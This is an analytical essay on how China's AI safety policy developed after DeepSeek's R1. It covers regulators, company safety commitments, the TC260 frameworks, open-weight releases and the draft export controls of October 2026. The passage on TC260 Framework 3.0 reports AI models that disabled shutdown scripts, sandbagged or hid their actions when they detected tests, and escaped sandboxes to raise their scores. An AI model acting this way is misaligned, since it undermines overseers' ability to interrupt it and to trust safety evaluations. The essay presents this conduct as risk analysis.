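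An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but the exact relationship is unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision to produce a domestic testing body. CnAISDA is not one, and in 2025 it worked more like a diplomatic body than a safety institute.

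The people who lead it seem sincere, and several were giving warnings well before R1. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In June 2025 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements compiled by the American research institute MIRI, also quotes an April 2026 panel. Zeng said there that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, called existing international AI agreements "fragmented".

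These scientists have access to people in power. Xue has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, and Xi once wrote Yao a letter praising him highly. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a group whose vice-chairs come from state cybersecurity bodies, a police research institute and an industry ministry think tank. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

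Other experts are less worried. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank and a founding member of CnAISDA, published a report on AI safety. CAICT accepted that AGI could lead to loss of control but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported the ranking and CAICT's finding that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT works closely with both the ministry and the companies, so its priorities may matter more in practice than Zeng's warnings. CAICT published the ranking before Xi's Shanghai speech, and its view may have changed since.

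### What companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. An industry alliance that works closely with CAICT drafted them. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), be more open with outsiders and advance research on frontier safety. CAICT asked them to report on their progress by 15 March 2025. The commitments were voluntary, and they put less emphasis on defining when a risk becomes too great than the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024.

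The companies made these promises before R1, so later events are a better test of whether concern grew. In July 2025 CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version of them with more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it. According to AI Frontiers, no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then. In February 2026, thirteen companies signed further commitments on AI agents.

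The companies publish very little about their safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and for only nine by the time of launch. Companies may have run tests in private, and some of the models are older than the commitments, but the figures are still poor for an industry that had promised more openness.

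Chinese AI companies showed some signs of greater concern for safety in late 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that the GLM-5.3 model had come out in stages, and that Kimi, a rival model, had new limits on cyber offence. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a December Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), argued that Chinese AI companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

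### Safety as political control

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, objects that much of what Beijing calls AI safety protects the party. Its *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Similarly, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), citing research from July 2026, reported that political requirements had increasingly become part of the technical standards for generative AI. Under such standards, a chatbot that hides true information about Chinese politics can count as safer than one that provides it.

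The objection weakens Tse's figures most, since more standards and more removed products could just mean more censorship. It applies much less to Yao's warning about deceptive models or to tests of whether a model would help make chemical weapons. The China Media Project itself thinks scientists and policymakers in both countries are right to seek talks on catastrophic risks.

Concordia AI replies that tools built for political control can also serve other purposes. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng suggested that if regulators began to worry about biological weapons, they could add questions about them to the safety assessments that developers already file. This is plausible, because getting companies to file at all is a large part of the work, and the CAC has done it. But checking answers for forbidden content takes different skills from finding out whether a model could help build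 a weapon or would hide what it can do. The strength of the reply therefore depends on which questions regulators have since added.

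## Whether the rules constrain developers, and whether DeepSeek was the cause

Chinese regulators enforce rules on AI, but mostly those about content. Specialised CAC teams audit generative AI services, and according to the Carnegie Endowment analysts they concentrate on whether a model answers politically sensitive questions acceptably. The main new duty since R1 also concerns content. In March 2025 regulators adopted measures, mandatory from September, that require companies to label AI-generated material both with a visible notice and in the file's metadata.

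The labelling rule does constrain developers. It has a start date, and outsiders can check the result. It helps against deepfakes and fraud, but a developer whose model explained how to make a nerve agent could comply by labelling the explanation as AI-generated. Rules on deepfakes that took effect in January 2023, two years before R1, already required labels.

### TC260's voluntary frameworks

Loss of control appears mainly in voluntary guidance. TC260 has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 2.0, in 2025, added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps that principle and is far more specific about what could go wrong.

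The 2024 framework presented AI escaping human control as a future possibility. Version 3.0 describes behaviour that, according to industry reports, has already occurred. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed their actions. A few broke out of isolated test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt the models and whether safety tests can be trusted.

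TC260 lists risks specific to AI agents, including excessive permissions, hijacked goals and corrupted memory, and includes an appendix on managing them. It writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to foresee and control it. It warns that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models and that no one can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them, and it doesn't say which kind is safer.

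The framework still calls innovation the "first priority", and it recommends regulatory sandboxes where developers have room to make mistakes. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. Version 3.0 is strong evidence that the experts who advise the CAC understand frontier AI risk, but it does little to show that any developer has to act on that risk.

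The CAC could still add tests for loss of control to the safety assessments that developers file, but TC260 has described the danger in three versions of the framework without requiring developers to address it.

### Open weights

Open-weight releases are the hardest test of safety policy because regulators cannot undo them. A government very concerned about catastrophic misuse would probably restrict them early, but China has had strong industrial reasons to encourage them.

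The most important reason developers publish their models' weights is the shortage of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, cites Liang's estimate that China has only 5% of America's computing power. A company with few chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware and improve it. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a published model, which reduces the industry's dependence on Nvidia's software. Many developers also stay open to gain users, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026).

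Cheung and Wang argue that open weights also fit Beijing's security priorities, which include sovereignty and development. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can switch it off. This is a good explanation of why a government so concerned with control tolerates open weights, but this kind of security does not make the models less dangerous.

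The releases have continued as the models have improved. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights on 27 July. Concordia AI's risk indices had risen sharply by August, which means that safeguards were not keeping up with the models' capabilities. Developers haven't necessarily become more careless, since a more capable model can be riskier with the same safeguards.

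Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) cites an American and British government analysis of Kimi K3. The analysis rated the offensive cyber abilities of top Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop cyber exploits. Beijing could have blocked the release, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models.

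Webster thinks Beijing has not decided at what point to restrict open models. Officials are probably confident that surveillance and identity checks would stop dissidents from using them to organise. A major cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might change their minds, though they could respond with better safeguards and still allow open releases. They may also think they have time to decide. People in Silicon Valley generally estimate that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, so Americans should encounter any new danger first. Relying on this is risky, because the Americans would have to notice the danger and make it known before a Chinese company released a model that posed the same danger.

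Cheung and Wang see more movement, toward what Chinese scholars call tiered governance. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers of basic models should only have to file with regulators. Frontier models would need security assessments and face export controls, and the most sensitive ones would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of model weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

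Cheung and Wang acknowledge that none of these scholars' proposals had reached legislation. Their best evidence is that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China said officials were weighing the models' competitiveness against security risk.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Banned items would include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, models trained on the state's "core data", and high-performance agents built for the military, critical infrastructure or central government work.

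The core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model passed any one of three thresholds, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains:

- at least 10^26 computing operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capabilities that rank among the world's top ten.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Separate thresholds cover agent abilities, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once or choosing accurately among 200 outside tools.

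The exemptions would remove much of the proposed controls' effect. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could still circulate. 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that future open releases could get automatic licences, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that approval would be almost immediate. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps, websites and APIs. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that installing a restricted model abroad would need a licence, which could also be automatic if the company used its own cloud.

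ERNIE 5.0 would face the tightest control of the four models because it is closed. This makes more sense if the main aim is to protect valuable technology that foreigners do not yet have than if it is to prevent misuse, since Baidu can monitor and update a closed model, while nobody can recall an open one.

The announcement by 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce, already requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from the state broadcaster's account Yuyuantantian, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. DeepSeek had to tell the government about a release, but it completed the release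 within a week of the announcement.

Even so, officials now get advance notice of at least some releases, and they could stop making the licences automatic if they later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish. Cheung and Wang were right that Beijing was building a tiered system. But the draft postpones deciding where to stop on open weights, much as Webster described.

The stated reasons for the export controls mix safety with rivalry. The ministry's spokesperson said that criminals or other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology against critical systems, and that AI must remain under human control. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts also stressed the need to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The list's ban on exporting malicious-code generators is a plausible safety measure,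 but its controls on chip design and solar-panel manufacturing do little to prevent an AI accident. Because the controls apply only to exports, they don't restrict what a Chinese company may train or deploy at home.

The public could comment until 15 November. It is not clear how the ministries have responded, but the registration requirement applies until a revised catalogue takes effect. Lawyers who took part in earlier consultations told Yuyuantantian that companies mainly wanted clearer instructions.

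### Confidence, weakness and the policy cycle

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment have the most developed theory of how DeepSeek could have changed policy. They argue that Beijing loosens control over technology companies when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong, and that a weak economy also encourages loosening and a strong one tightening.

From 2017 to early 2020, China wanted to catch up in AI, so the government spent heavily and regulated little. By 2020, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and in 2021 the economy grew by 8.4%, so leaders thought they could regulate more strictly. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote the first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ChatGPT then showed how far China had fallen behind, in a year when growth dropped to about 3%. The government then softened its draft rules on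 generative AI.

R1 restored confidence while the economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan consider this the first time since 2017 that the two pressures have pulled in opposite directions, and they don't predict which will have more effect. Their theory implies that DeepSeek's success should have made policy stricter, and that any loosening after January 2025 should be due mainly to slow growth. This is the opposite of the claim that DeepSeek pushed China from safety toward acceleration.

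The theory fits the broad history well, but it rests on only a few turns of the cycle, and each had other causes. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 also hit private tutoring, which had nothing to do with confidence in AI. In the first period, when China thought it was behind, the economy was growing by about 6.5% a year, so the two pressures did not fully align then either.

Confidence can also lead regulators to loosen rules. Singer and Sheehan themselves suggest that the CAC approved chatbots faster in 2024 partly because it had become confident that companies could control their models' output. They add that a forbidden chatbot answer reaches one user, whereas a forbidden social media post can reach millions. The "control" in their theory is mostly control over information, data and companies, so even if R1 caused more of it, dangerous models would not necessarily become safer.

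### The order of events and rival causes

The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff and investors are the clearest case of tightening that R1 caused. They came within months, applied to the company that had just succeeded, and would have made little sense before R1. DeepSeek was probably not the reason for the labelling measures, which came only two months after R1 and extended a duty from 2023. TC260 had also started its series of frameworks before R1.

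DeepSeek also seems to have made other companies more open. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said R1 changed the leadership's thinking by showing that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from related services. This is unusually direct evidence of DeepSeek's influence on a company's strategy, and it shows that open release could spread after R1 without a change in government policy.

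American chip controls explain much of the rest of the turn to openness. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the controls of October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT a month later as "dual shocks" to Chinese developers, who soon began to release open-weight models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, also links China's emphasis on open models and rapid deployment to its limited access to chips. These pressures began more than two years before R1, so DeepSeek's success did not create the reasons for the strategy. It did show that the strategy could work, which may have mattered a great deal.

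Slow economic growth explains the government's push to deploy AI better than DeepSeek's success does. The push began before R1 made deployment cheaper. If DeepSeek had failed, local governments could still have built on Alibaba's open models, perhaps less enthusiastically, since those models were improving quickly by the end of 2024.

AI agents are a more likely cause of the newer safety measures than DeepSeek. TC260 attributes its 2026 revision to the shift from systems that answer questions to systems that carry out tasks, and most of its new examples involve models acting without permission. R1 helped make later agents possible, but it only produced text, and a regulator worried about models breaking out of sandboxes and disabling shutdown scripts is reacting to what agents have done since.

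The export controls came 21 months after R1 and had more immediate triggers. 荣 emphasises the case of Manus, a Chinese-developed agent whose company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and blocked the deal in April 2026. Yuyuantantian dates the first work on the draft controls to the first half of 2026, which fits this explanation well. The requirement to register when a company comes under foreign control also closely matches the Manus case.

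Anthropic's Mythos model is the most likely influence on the items about cyberattacks. Anthropic used it to find long-standing flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to organisations it trusted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own. An American model may therefore have strengthened the case for both caution and acceleration in China. DeepSeek contributed less directly to the export controls, by helping to convince officials that Chinese companies had technology worth keeping at home.
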